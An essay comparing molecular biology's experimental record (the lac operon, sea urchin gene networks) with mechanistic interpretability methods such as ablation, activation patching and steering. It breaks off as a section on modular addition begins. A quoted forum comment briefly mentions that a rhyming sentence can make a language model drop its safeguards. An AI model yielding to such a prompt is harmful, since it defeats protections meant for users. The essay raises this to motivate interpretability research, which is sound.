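# What molecular biology's mixed record suggests about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability

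## What do the two fields study, and why compare them?

Molecular biology is the study of the large molecules in living things, mainly DNA, RNA and proteins, and of the mechanisms they take part in. It developed in the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists and chemists joined geneticists in asking what a gene physically is. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field within artificial intelligence. Its researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the working parts inside it and tracing how they affect one another.

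Neither cells nor neural networks come with a design document. Evolution produced the cell, and a training procedure produces the network by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights, often billions of them) until its outputs are good. Engineers write that procedure, but they do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces and almost never do, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). So researchers in both fields take the system apart, work out what each part does, and try to explain the whole from the parts. Molecular biologists have done this for about seventy years, with mixed results, and their record is some evidence of how well the same strategy will work on neural networks.

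Molecular biologists can read an organism's entire genome and delete a chosen gene, much as interpretability researchers can read every weight in a model and switch off any part of it. The biologists' failures are worth studying here because, where they had that access and still could not explain the organism, poor instruments cannot be the only reason. Failures in neuroscience are harder to interpret, although the field seems more closely related because artificial neural networks took their name and first inspiration from the brain. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of a brain at once, so when one of their explanations fails, it is hard to say whether the strategy or the missing data was at fault.

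### Genes, proteins and regulation

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. The human genome has more than 3 billion pairs of them. In the simplest case, a gene is a stretch of DNA from which the cell makes a protein. The cell first copies the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA. It then works along the RNA three bases at a time, adding one amino acid to a growing chain for each triplet, or codon. For the codon CAC, for example, it adds histidine. The finished chain folds into a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions.

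This picture, in which one stretch of DNA codes for one protein, did not last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005), biologists in the late 1970s found overlapping genes, and genes whose coding stretches are far apart, separated by non-coding DNA. A cell can splice the coding stretches of one gene together in different ways to make several proteins. Biologists had to rethink what a gene was after using the concept in explanations for decades.

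Cells in the same body carry nearly the same genes but use different ones. Which genes a cell uses depends partly on regulatory DNA. This includes promoters, where copying starts, and nearby or distant stretches that raise a gene's activity (enhancers) or lower it (silencers). Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower the activity of a gene. One of them, PAX6, helps direct the growth of the eye. According to *The PAX Genes*, a review of the family it belongs to, PAX6 binds to the regulatory regions of many genes, activates those that eye tissue needs, represses those that belong to other tissues, and keeps its own gene active. Because transcription factors are themselves made from genes, one gene can regulate another, which can regulate others in turn. Biologists draw this as a graph, with an arrow for each activation or repression, and call it a transcription network.

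### Inside a transformer

The networks behind current chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this machinery in a way that makes it easier to analyze. Each token position has a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Earlier layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

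Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. If x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at position j, a head adds this vector to the stream at position i:

W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

Here A<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position i puts on position j, the matrix W<sub>V</sub> selects what to copy, and W<sub>O</sub> determines how the copy enters the stream. The head computes new A values for each text, while the two matrices stay fixed after training. The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the transformer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

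Heads and neurons look like a ready-made parts list, but many of them do not have a single job. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one connection stands for 25 possible links, and nobody can examine them separately. (A common hypothesis about the cause, superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them.)

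Olah and colleagues therefore used a different unit, the feature, which is a pattern of activity, often spread over several neurons, that represents one concept, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Mathematically, it is a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom. For language models, researchers usually extract features by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to represent the network's activity using only a few active features at a time. A network's features, unlike its neurons, are therefore partly a product of the tool used to extract them.

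### Removing, restoring and forcing

To learn what a part does, researchers in both fields interfere with it and watch what changes, because they can't tell from a list of parts.

The simplest experiment is to remove a part. A knockout is an organism or cell in which a biologist has deleted or disabled one gene. Flies without a working version of PAX6 have no eyes, so in flies the gene is necessary for eyes. The counterpart in networks is ablation, which means switching off a part, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, gives "knockout" as another name for it. Unlike deleting a gene, ablation requires researchers to choose what replaces the missing activity. The crudest choice is zero, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that part, so the damage can come from the unusual value and not from the loss of the part. Many researchers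 instead substitute the part's average activity, or its activity on some other input.

Removing a gene and seeing a trait disappear doesn't show that the gene was responsible, because the mutant may carry a second mutation that nobody noticed. To rule this out, biologists perform a rescue, in which they put a working copy of the gene back and check that the trait returns. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, rate removal followed by rescue as stronger evidence than a collection of independent mutants, which can only make a coincidence less likely. Rescues also rely on assumptions. *Sensitivity to expression levels underlies differential dominance of a putative null allele*, a study of a fly gene, points out that experimenters often assume, without testing, that a single normal copy restores normal function.

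Activation patching, which replaces a part's activity with its activity from another input, is the closest equivalent to a rescue in a network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which the model would normally complete with "Rome", but overwrites one part's activity with the saved values. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test doesn't detect parts that deal with English grammar, while ablation would detect those too.

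Patching can run in two directions. Copying a part's activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a part C is active only when A and B are both active. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one of them does not bring it back. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who ran only the restoring test in the first case, or only the corrupting test in the second, would find C but miss both A and B.

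A patch also restores more than a genetic rescue does. A rescue gives the animal back one missing gene, whereas a patch gives a part activity that already reflects the computation of every earlier part in the clean run. A part close to the output can therefore restore the right answer even if it did none of the recall. Heimersheim and Nanda call this a crucial intuition to keep in mind.

Researchers can also switch a part on where it is normally off, which biologists call forced expression. *Novel small-eye allele in paired box gene 6 (Pax6)* recounts that in 1995 Walter Gehring's group activated the mouse version of PAX6 in the antennae and legs of flies, and eyes grew there. The counterpart in networks is steering, which means adding a direction to the network's activity, or turning up a feature, to change what the model does. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum essay, mentions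 engineers who used steering to make language models talk like pirates.

Geneticists often use one phrase to summarize the results of removing a gene and of forcing it on. *Modeling congenital disease and inborn errors of development in Drosophila melanogaster*, for example, describes the fly's version of PAX6 as "both necessary and sufficient" to specify eye development. Strictly, the gene is not sufficient. Gehring's flies grew insect eyes although the gene came from a mouse, so the fly must have supplied most of what it takes to build an eye.

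"Sufficiency is always a conditional claim," writes the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay in an essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. Activating a structure in the brainstem may make a mouse cry out, but only if the mouse has lungs and vocal cords, and only if the circuits in between are in a suitable chemical state, which the experimenter has not measured. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defends the phrase against a proposal to abandon it, arguing that the critics rely on too narrow a meaning. The phrase does little harm among people who mentally add "in this animal, under these conditions". For neural networks, the unstated condition is the choice of prompts. A patching result holds for the kind of prompt the researcher tried, but may not hold for others.

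There is also a gap between showing that a part matters and knowing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. Ablating, patching or steering a part can show that it is causally relevant, but the result may still fit several accounts of its role. To choose between them, a researcher has to name the operation the part supposedly performs and derive which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Casadevall and colleagues likewise argue that loss and gain of function together are stronger evidence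 than either alone.

### Three grades of success

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Many published explanations in both fields don't meet this standard but still have value, so grading them is useful.

The lowest grade is explaining what someone has already observed. For example, a biologist finds that a mutant lacks eyes and traces the defect to a gene, or an interpretability researcher maps the circuit behind an answer a model has already given. Such explanations may be correct, but they have not yet faced much testing that could show them to be wrong, and two incompatible explanations can fit the same observations.

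The next grade is predicting the result of an intervention that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues proposed this as the test for circuits, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. Predictions vary in range as well as accuracy, and a circuit that gives correct predictions for one type of sentence may be useless for another.

The highest grade of explanation permits control, meaning that someone can use it to produce a chosen result reliably and without breaking other things. Control does not always require the lower grades. An engineer can find by trial and error that a certain feature makes a model talk like a pirate without knowing how the feature produces the words. Prediction is also possible without control. Geneticists can predict that mice with two defective copies of the PAX6 gene will die shortly after birth, but that knowledge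 alone does not enable them to prevent the deaths.

### How the comparison took hold

Olah and colleagues did much to popularize the analogy between circuits and biology in *Zoom In*, which they wrote at OpenAI. They began with the microscope, which let biologists see cells and changed what they studied, and asked whether the study of neural networks had reached a similar point. They proposed that individual neurons, and even individual weights, were worth serious investigation, and called the study of circuits a "cellular biology of deep learning".

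Olah and colleagues took Theodor Schwann as their model for how to start such a field. In 1839 Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered three claims of their own, which they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third. They thought the work could continue if that claim proved false, but that it would change a good deal, much as biology would look different if every species had its own unrelated set of organelles and proteins.

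Chris Olah went further in a blog post the next year, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). It compares polysemantic neurons to pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several seemingly unrelated traits. *Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization* calls PAX6 a typical example. Mice with two defective copies of the gene have only remnants of eyes, but they die from a defect of the nose. The analogy is suggestive but inexact, because a gene is called pleiotropic for its effects, while the cat-and-car neuron is called polysemantic for the inputs that activate it. Olah's three-sentence entry on the subject suggests only that each field might have something to learn from the other.

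The post makes more use of circuit motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur across a network. Systems biologists had used motifs to make sense of transcription networks, since understanding a motif once makes it easier to understand other circuits that contain it. Olah reports that one motif can simplify some circuits in the early layers of vision networks by as much as 50 times. Another, the "toggle switch", in which two elements repress each other, has a counterpart in a circuit that distinguishes left-facing dog heads from right-facing ones. But the classic methods for studying motifs assume very sparse graphs, and neural network weights are not sparse by default. Biologists find motifs by counting which small patterns occur more often than expected by chance. When nearly every neuron in one layer connects to nearly every neuron in the next, nearly every pattern is present, so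 counting them is not very informative.

Olah warns that the post is "speculative and non-rigorous", that it leans towards Olah's own work, and that its section on evolution was written by a lay person in biology. The correspondences also shift between entries. Neurons correspond to genes in one entry and features do in another; elsewhere the weights are DNA, or the features are species in an ecosystem. Anyone who applies a lesson about genes to a neural network therefore has to say which part of the network they mean.

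*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of an Anthropic model, opens by comparing its task to a biologist's. It notes that evolution and training both follow simple principles and both produce intricate mechanisms. It suggests that features may be the basic units of a model, as cells are of an organism, but warns against taking this too literally because cells are well defined and features are not. Josh Batson, who worked on the study, has since described the approach as "very much a biological type of analysis" in an interview with MIT Technology Review, as reported by Futurism.

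*Interpretability through two lenses* favors imitating physics rather than biology, by looking for a few simple laws that hold across all networks, much as temperature and pressure summarize the state of a gas. One commenter replied that many dangerous failures are narrow. If a single rhyming sentence can get a model to drop its safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal that weakness. This is a good reason to keep studying small parts, though they may not turn out to be intelligible.

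### What a comparison can establish

Biology's record can give reasons to expect something of neural networks, but not proof. The strength of each reason depends on why something happened in biology. Motif analysis worked in transcription networks partly because they are sparse, so its success there is weak evidence that it will work on a dense network, and stronger evidence that it will work on one trained to be sparse. A result that depended on the chemistry of DNA would not carry over at all. Schwann's claim that cells form like crystals was also an analogy, and it failed because cells form when other cells divide, whereas crystals do not form by division.

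The differences between the two fields can help the comparison as well as weaken it. An interpretability researcher can see every weight in a network and run it on the same input as often as needed, changing one thing each time, which a biologist cannot do with a mouse. An expectation borrowed from biology is therefore easier to test on a network than it was for biologists to arrive at.

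## When did knowing the parts let biologists predict a cell?

The lac operon is a group of three neighbouring genes in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and biologists probably understand its regulation better than that of any other genes. One of them, lacZ, codes for an enzyme that splits the sugar lactose. A bacterium makes hardly any of this enzyme until lactose is present, and then makes up to about a thousand times as much. In the 1950s François Jacob and Jacques Monod tried to work out how lactose causes this increase. They could not sequence DNA or isolate the molecules involved, so they had to infer the mechanism from mutants.

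### Jacob and Monod's repressor

Some mutants made the enzyme even without lactose. Many had a defect in a gene that Jacob and Monod called I, which lies near lacZ. One explanation was that the normal I gene makes a repressor, a substance that blocks production of the enzyme until lactose removes the block. Another was that the mutant gene makes a substance that mimics lactose. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a cell that contains both versions of the gene. Without lactose, a repressor from the normal version would block production, whereas a mimic from the mutant version would keep it going.

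In 1959 Jacob, Monod and the American biochemist Arthur Pardee mated bacteria so that normal copies of I and lacZ entered cells in which both were defective. The recipients began to make the enzyme within minutes, even without lactose. After about an hour production tailed off, unless the researchers added an inducer (lactose or a similar compound that switches the genes on). A mimic already in the recipients should have kept production going. A repressor explains the delay, because the newly arrived I gene takes time to make enough of it.

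Jacob and Monod then used partial diploids. Bacteria normally have one copy of each gene, but partial diploids carry a second copy of a few genes on a separate ring of DNA. In the table, Z is the enzyme gene and O is the operator, a site next to it. A plus marks a working version and a minus marks a broken one. O<sup>c</sup> is a mutant operator, and I<sup>s</sup> is an unusual mutant form of I.

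| First copy | Second copy | Enzyme without inducer | Enzyme with inducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | none | no | yes |
| I<sup>−</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | none | yes | yes |
| I<sup>−</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>−</sup> | no | yes |
| I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>c</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | none | yes | yes |
| I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>c</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>−</sup> | yes | yes |
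| I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>c</sup> Z<sup>−</sup> | I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | no | yes |
| I<sup>s</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | I<sup>+</sup> O<sup>+</sup> Z<sup>+</sup> | no | no |

A cell's only working I gene still controls the working enzyme gene, Z, when the two are on different pieces of DNA, so the I gene's product, the repressor, must diffuse through the cell. A mutant operator keeps enzyme production on only if it lies beside a working Z gene, as expected if the operator is where the repressor binds. Jacob and Monod explained the I<sup>s</sup> mutation as producing a repressor that still binds the operator but no longer responds to the inducer.

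These rules also cover combinations that are not in the table. A cell with I<sup>s</sup> and a single, mutant operator should make the enzyme all the time, because its repressor, which would never detach from a normal operator, cannot bind the mutant one. Such cells do make the enzyme all the time. The predictions in the table did not depend on what the repressor is made of, which Jacob and Monod got wrong. They suggested in 1961 that it was RNA, but in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and found that it was a protein.

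### From yes or no to a number

The table predicts only whether a cell makes the enzyme. To predict how much it makes, biophysicists calculate how often the repressor is bound to the operator, where it stops RNA polymerase from starting to copy the enzyme's gene into RNA.

Suppose that every repressor is always somewhere on the DNA, either at the operator or at one of N other places that it binds weakly. It prefers the operator to any single one of those places by a factor of exp(−Δε/kT), but there are millions of them. With R repressors in the cell, the odds that one of them occupies the operator are therefore (R/N)·exp(−Δε/kT) to 1. The cell can copy the gene only while the operator is free, which gives:

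fold-change = 1 / (1 + (R/N) · exp(−Δε/kT))

Fold-change is the gene's expression (how much product the cell makes from it) with the repressor present, divided by its expression without the repressor. R is the number of repressors, counted in pairs of protein subunits, the smallest form that works. N is about 4.6 million, the length of the *E. coli* genome in base pairs. Δε is the energy of binding the operator minus the average energy of binding elsewhere, so a more negative value means tighter binding. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Transcriptional Regulation through Signaling*, derive the formula using the approximations that the polymerase occupies its own site only about 1% of the time and that repressors in their inactive shape hardly bind the operator.

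If a cell has 100 repressors and an operator with Δε = −13.9 kT, then exp(13.9) is about 1.09 million and R/N is about 0.0000217, so the odds of occupation are about 24 to 1. The fold-change is 1/24.7, or about 0.04, so the repressor cuts expression to 4% of its full level. With a weaker operator, at Δε = −9.7 kT, the odds fall by a factor of 67, to about 0.35 to 1, and the fold-change rises to about 0.74. Both energies are measured values for natural *E. coli* operators, O2 and O3.

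The inducer enters through the number of repressors that are able to bind. Each repressor flips between an active and an inactive shape, and the inducer binds the inactive shape more tightly, so adding inducer leaves more of the repressors inactive. If c is the concentration of inducer, the fraction that remains active is:

p(c) = (1 + c/K<sub>A</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / [(1 + c/K<sub>A</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + exp(−Δε<sub>AI</sub>/kT) · (1 + c/K<sub>I</sub>)<sup>2</sup>]

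K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>I</sub> measure how weakly the inducer binds the active and inactive shapes, and Δε<sub>AI</sub> is the energy difference between the shapes. The squares appear because each repressor has two sites for the inducer. Replacing R with p(c)·R gives the full formula.

Razo-Mejia and colleagues put K<sub>A</sub> at 139 micromolar, K<sub>I</sub> at 0.53 micromolar and Δε<sub>AI</sub> at 4.5 kT. With these values, 99% of the repressors are active when there is no inducer. At 5 micromolar of inducer, just under half are active, but expression in the O2 operator example rises only from 4% to 8%, because there are so many repressors that half of them are enough to keep the gene mostly off. At 50 micromolar, only 2% remain active, and expression reaches 70%.

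### One strain fitted, 17 predicted

Razo-Mejia and colleagues tested the formula on 18 strains of *E. coli*. They combined six levels of repressor, from about 22 to 1,740 per cell, with three operators, O2, O3 and O1, which binds the repressor most strongly (−15.3 kT). The operator controlled a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, so the cells' brightness showed how strongly the gene was expressed. Earlier experiments had supplied the repressor counts, the binding energies and Δε<sub>AI</sub>. One strain's response to inducer isn't enough to determine Δε<sub>AI</sub>, because changes in K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>I</sub> can cancel out a change in it. The team fitted K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>I</sub> to a single strain, with 260 repressors per cell and O2, and then calculated the curves for the other 17 with no further fitting.

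They report agreement "with a few notable exceptions". These include a systematic shift in every strain with O3 and every strain with 1,220 or 1,740 repressors, which together make up ten of the 17 strains. The shifts do not mean the theory failed, because all 216 measurements still lie close to one curve when plotted against the free energy the formula assigns them. Some of the discrepancy probably comes from the inputs. Each operator energy is uncertain by 0.1 or 0.2 kT, and an error of up to 0.2 kT can put the result of the first worked example anywhere between 0.033 and 0.049.

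However, even when Razo-Mejia and colleagues refitted all the parameters together, the model still predicted the wrong steepness for the response to inducer in the O3 strains. They tried letting inactive repressors bind the operator, dropping the assumption about weakly binding polymerase, and allowing for changes in the number of gene copies as cells grow and divide. None of this worked, and they left the discrepancy as an open question.

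An ordinary S-shaped curve (a Hill function) would have fitted the first strain just as well. But its parameters describe only the shape of that one curve, so it can't predict what happens when the cell has five times as many repressors. The formula can, because repressor number, operator strength and inducer concentration appear in it as separate quantities, each of which an experimenter can change. Its success doesn't confirm every assumption behind it, since models that don't assume equilibrium lead to the same formula.

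### Predicting double mutants

In *Predictive shifts in free energy couple mutations to their phenotypic consequences*, Chure, Razo-Mejia and colleagues (2019) tested whether the theory still works when the repressor is mutated. They made three mutations in the part of the protein that binds DNA and four in the part that binds the inducer. For each mutant, they refitted the relevant parameters on one strain, then predicted the mutant's behaviour with other repressor levels or other operators.

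The mutations in the DNA-binding part changed only Δε, and accounting for that change was enough to predict most of the curves. For the inducer-binding part, the simplest guess was that a mutation changes only K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>I</sub>. Chure and colleagues wrote that this guess "failed spectacularly" for two of the four mutants. If it were right, the mutants would behave normally without inducer, but these two let through far more expression than normal. Their mutations had also changed Δε<sub>AI</sub>, so that only about 10% of the repressors were active even without inducer. Once Chure and colleagues refitted that parameter as well, the predictions worked.

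They then combined one mutation of each kind to make nine double mutants, and predicted how each would behave from its two single mutants, without adjusting any parameters. The formula multiplies the effects of the two mutations, which means that their energies add but their changes in expression do not. With 260 repressors, the O2 operator and no inducer, the fitted values give expression of about 2% for the normal repressor, 23% for one DNA-binding mutant (Q18A) and 28% for one inducer-binding mutant (Q291K). Adding the two increases would put the double mutant at 49%, but the formula gives 87%. A geneticist who looked only at expression might conclude that the mutations interact (called epistasis), even though each has the same effect on the energy whether or not the other is present.

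All the measurements of the nine double mutants fell within the 95% credible regions of the predictions. For some mutants this was not a very demanding test. The fitted K<sub>A</sub> of one of them could lie anywhere from 400 to 1,100 micromolar, which widened the credible regions. Another double mutant repressed so weakly that the gene was fully on at every concentration, as predicted, but this made it impossible to measure the change in energy. The pairs that combined Q291K with either of the other two DNA-binding mutations are more convincing, because Q291K changes all three inducer parameters and the predictions still matched closely.

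If the parameters describe real molecules, they should also be measurable outside the cell. *In vitro transcription accurately predicts lac repressor phenotype in vivo* (Sochor, 2014) measured how much RNA a mix of purified repressor, DNA and polymerase produced in a test tube. The results predicted repression in living cells, but only after a correction for crowding inside the cell. Sochor also found that the repressor binds DNA much more weakly than earlier test-tube studies had indicated, and that the earlier values could not reproduce what happens in cells. So measuring a part in isolation can give the wrong number, even when the part is as well studied as the lac repressor.

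The circuit in these experiments is much simpler than the natural lac operon, which has three operators. The repressor can hold two of them at once by bending the DNA into a loop. The natural operon also responds to glucose through a separate activator, and one of its genes makes a protein that pumps inducer into the cell, so the operon reinforces its own activation. Razo-Mejia and colleagues used one operator and strains that do not make the pump, so they could assume that the inducer concentration was the same inside and outside the cell. They cite other work in which the same parameters account for looping and for extra operators that draw repressors away. Researchers have also tried this kind of theory on fruit fly enhancers.

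Jacob and Monod published their model in 1961, 57 years before the 2018 work on the 18 strains. Work on the formula didn't take up all of that time, but the 2018 predictions still depended on years of earlier measurements, many from the same laboratory. The predictions cover one repressor acting at one site, in a bacterium with more than 4,000 genes.

### Mapping the sea urchin embryo

In an animal embryo, dozens of transcription factors regulate one another as cells turn into different tissues. Biologists who study this usually ask which genes are on, in which cells and when, which is a coarser question than how much each gene is expressed. The most complete answer is for the purple sea urchin, *Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*, and comes largely from Eric Davidson's laboratory at Caltech. It covers the endomesoderm, the cells that later form the gut, skeleton, muscles and immune system.

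*Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins* (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016) describes how biologists assembled the network. They first looked for genes that code for transcription factors or for signals between cells, and recorded where and when the embryo uses each one. They kept the genes that are active only in particular places or at particular times, and initially set aside those that are active everywhere. Then they blocked the remaining genes one at a time and measured what happened to the others. To block a gene, they used morpholinos, synthetic strands that stick to the gene's messenger RNA and stop the cell from making the protein.

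If blocking gene A switches off gene C, A may act on C directly or through some gene B in between. To find out which, biologists looked for places in C's regulatory DNA where the product of A binds. They could attach that DNA to a reporter gene, destroy the binding sites and see whether the reporter still came on in the right cells. Building the network took hundreds of experiments, so its links are much better supported than those in large network diagrams based on statistical correlations.

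The regulatory DNA of even one gene can be complicated. *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* (Istrail and Peter, 2019) reviews endo16, a gene active in the embryo's gut. Its control region is 2,300 base pairs long and has more than 30 binding sites for 13 transcription factors, with the sites grouped into seven modules. One module can switch the gene on by itself. It also quadruples the effect of a second module, and the modules that keep the gene off in other tissues need it to work. These effects do not simply add up, but in 1998 Yuh, Bolouri and Davidson described them with a short set of logical and arithmetical rules.

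Biologists turned the results for the whole network into similar rules. If blocking either A or B sharply reduces C, then C needs both, and the rule is "A and B". The rule for a gene called gcm is more elaborate. It switches on if the cell receives a signal called Delta from its neighbour, or if two transcription factors, Gcm and Six1/2, are both present. Gcm is the protein made from gcm, and it also switches on a second gene, which switches on the gene for Six1/2. The three genes therefore form a loop that can stay on after the signal ends.

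Istrail and Peter calculate that if each step in such a loop takes an hour, a four-hour Delta signal leaves all three genes on permanently. A one-hour signal is too short to close the loop, so the genes turn off again. According to Ben-Tabou de-Leon (2016), in *Robustness and Accuracy in Sea Urchin Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks*, the embryo uses this difference to separate two tissues. Certain cells all receive Delta at first, but when they divide, only some of the daughters still touch the cells that display it. The loop closes in those daughters, and they become pigment cells. The others lose the signal too early and become gut.

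### The double-negative gate

The skeleton begins with the micromeres, a few small cells at the lower end of the early embryo. A protein from the egg, β-catenin, enters their nuclei and leads them to switch on a gene called pmar1. The rest of the mechanism, as *RAS-independent ERK activation by constitutively active KSR3 in non-chordate metazoa* summarizes it, consists of two repressions in a row:

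1. In most of the embryo pmar1 is off, and cells make a repressor called HesC.
2. HesC keeps the genes that start skeleton formation, such as alx1 and ets1, switched off.
3. In the descendants of the micromeres, Pmar1 (the protein made from pmar1) represses the gene for HesC.
4. Without HesC, alx1 and ets1 come on, and these cells go on to build the skeleton.

Biologists call this a double-negative gate. It lets Pmar1 switch genes on where it is present and keeps them off everywhere else. From this, biologists can predict that if every cell is made to produce Pmar1, HesC should disappear from the whole embryo and every cell should start down the skeletal path. When they force pmar1 on in every cell, the embryo turns into a ball of migrating cells of the kind that normally build the skeleton.

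Not all sea urchins have the gate. Martik and colleagues report that it appears to be completely missing in *Eucidaris*, a pencil urchin whose ancestors separated from those of the purple sea urchin more than 255 million years ago. In another pencil urchin, according to *Gene regulation of adult skeletogenesis in starfish*, Pmar1 acts through an unidentified repressor other than HesC. Yet pencil urchins and purple sea urchins grow similar larval skeletons, so a biologist could not have worked out from a larva's appearance alone which circuit built its skeleton.

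### Computing 30 hours of development

Biologists can follow one gate in their heads, but not 50 genes that affect one another in several tissues at once. Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, therefore turned the network into a Boolean computer model, in which each gene is either on or off. Davidson (2013), in *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, gives the general form of its rules: gene A is on if B and C were on three hours earlier and D was off two hours earlier. The program starts from the factors the egg supplies, keeps track of which cells are neighbours, and applies every rule in each of four regions of the embryo, hour by hour, until hour 30.

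The three-hour delay is roughly how long a sea urchin cell needs to make enough of one transcription factor to switch on the next gene. Davidson and a colleague had calculated it in 2003 from measured rates of RNA and protein production. The calculation also helps explain why a model without quantities can work. A gene switches on long before the factors that activate it reach their final levels, so those levels don't matter much.

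The model followed 33 genes in four regions, and Davidson reports that it correctly predicted the pattern between hours 18 and 30 for 130 of the 132 combinations. An hour-by-hour comparison, covering 2,772 combinations of gene, region and time, showed "very few significant discrepancies". The two errors were that brn1/2/4 came on in a region where the real embryo does not use it, and wnt8 stayed on too long. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review on the Node, a site for developmental biologists, attributes both errors to undiscovered inputs. When the modellers changed the delay from three hours to four, many genes came on at the wrong times.

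It is unclear how far 130 out of 132 counts as prediction, because Davidson's group had already used the observed expression patterns, together with the perturbation experiments, to work out the network. Running the model tested whether rules worked out one gene at a time would reproduce those same patterns when they all ran together. They could easily have failed, since each gene's inputs are themselves outputs of the model and an early mistake would spread. So the result is good evidence that the network is nearly complete, but weaker evidence that it can predict something new.

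Peter, Faure and Davidson also changed the model and compared the results with real experiments. When they removed Delta from the model's skeleton-forming cells, gcm and another gene stayed off in the neighbouring tissue and several gut genes turned on there instead, as in real embryos. But biologists had done that experiment before anyone built the model. The model also predicted that two other genes would turn off, which, according to the Node, nobody had yet checked.

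The most impressive test simulated a 1935 experiment in which Sven Hörstadius moved micromeres to the top of a sea urchin embryo and a complete second gut formed there. Peter, Faure and Davidson gave the cells at the top of the model embryo the egg factors that micromeres have. The surrounding cells then switched on the genes for mesoderm, front gut and back gut in successive rings, as in the real experiment. The result was known in advance, but the model produced it for an arrangement of cells that does not occur in normal development, using rules that describe only how each gene responds to its inputs.

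Davidson concluded that, for switching genes on and off in the early embryo, there is "not much room for other levels of explanation". That is reasonable, but the question is narrow. The model does not give amounts, and it can predict which cells will become gut but not describe how a sheet of them folds inwards to form a tube. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* (Deichmann, 2023), a historical study largely sympathetic to Davidson, lists both gaps among the model's shortcomings. The network also leaves out the genes that are on everywhere, although no cell could carry out any of its instructions without them.

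The model took about a decade of work, according to Caltech's 2012 announcement, while *From Genes to Gonads*, a more recent review, counts four decades of experiments on the network. With the model, biologists could account for about 50 of the sea urchin's roughly 23,000 genes, in one part of the embryo, for the first 30 hours of an animal that can live for decades. Davidson said that a model of the complete embryo was only a matter of time, effort and resources. By 2016 the network had grown to more than 100 transcription factors, according to Martik and colleagues, and biologists were still adding to it by blocking one gene at a time.

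## When have circuits predicted what a network does?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. A small network trained on this task came to play roughly the same role in interpretability as the lac operon did in molecular biology. Both were simple enough that researchers could hope to explain them completely.

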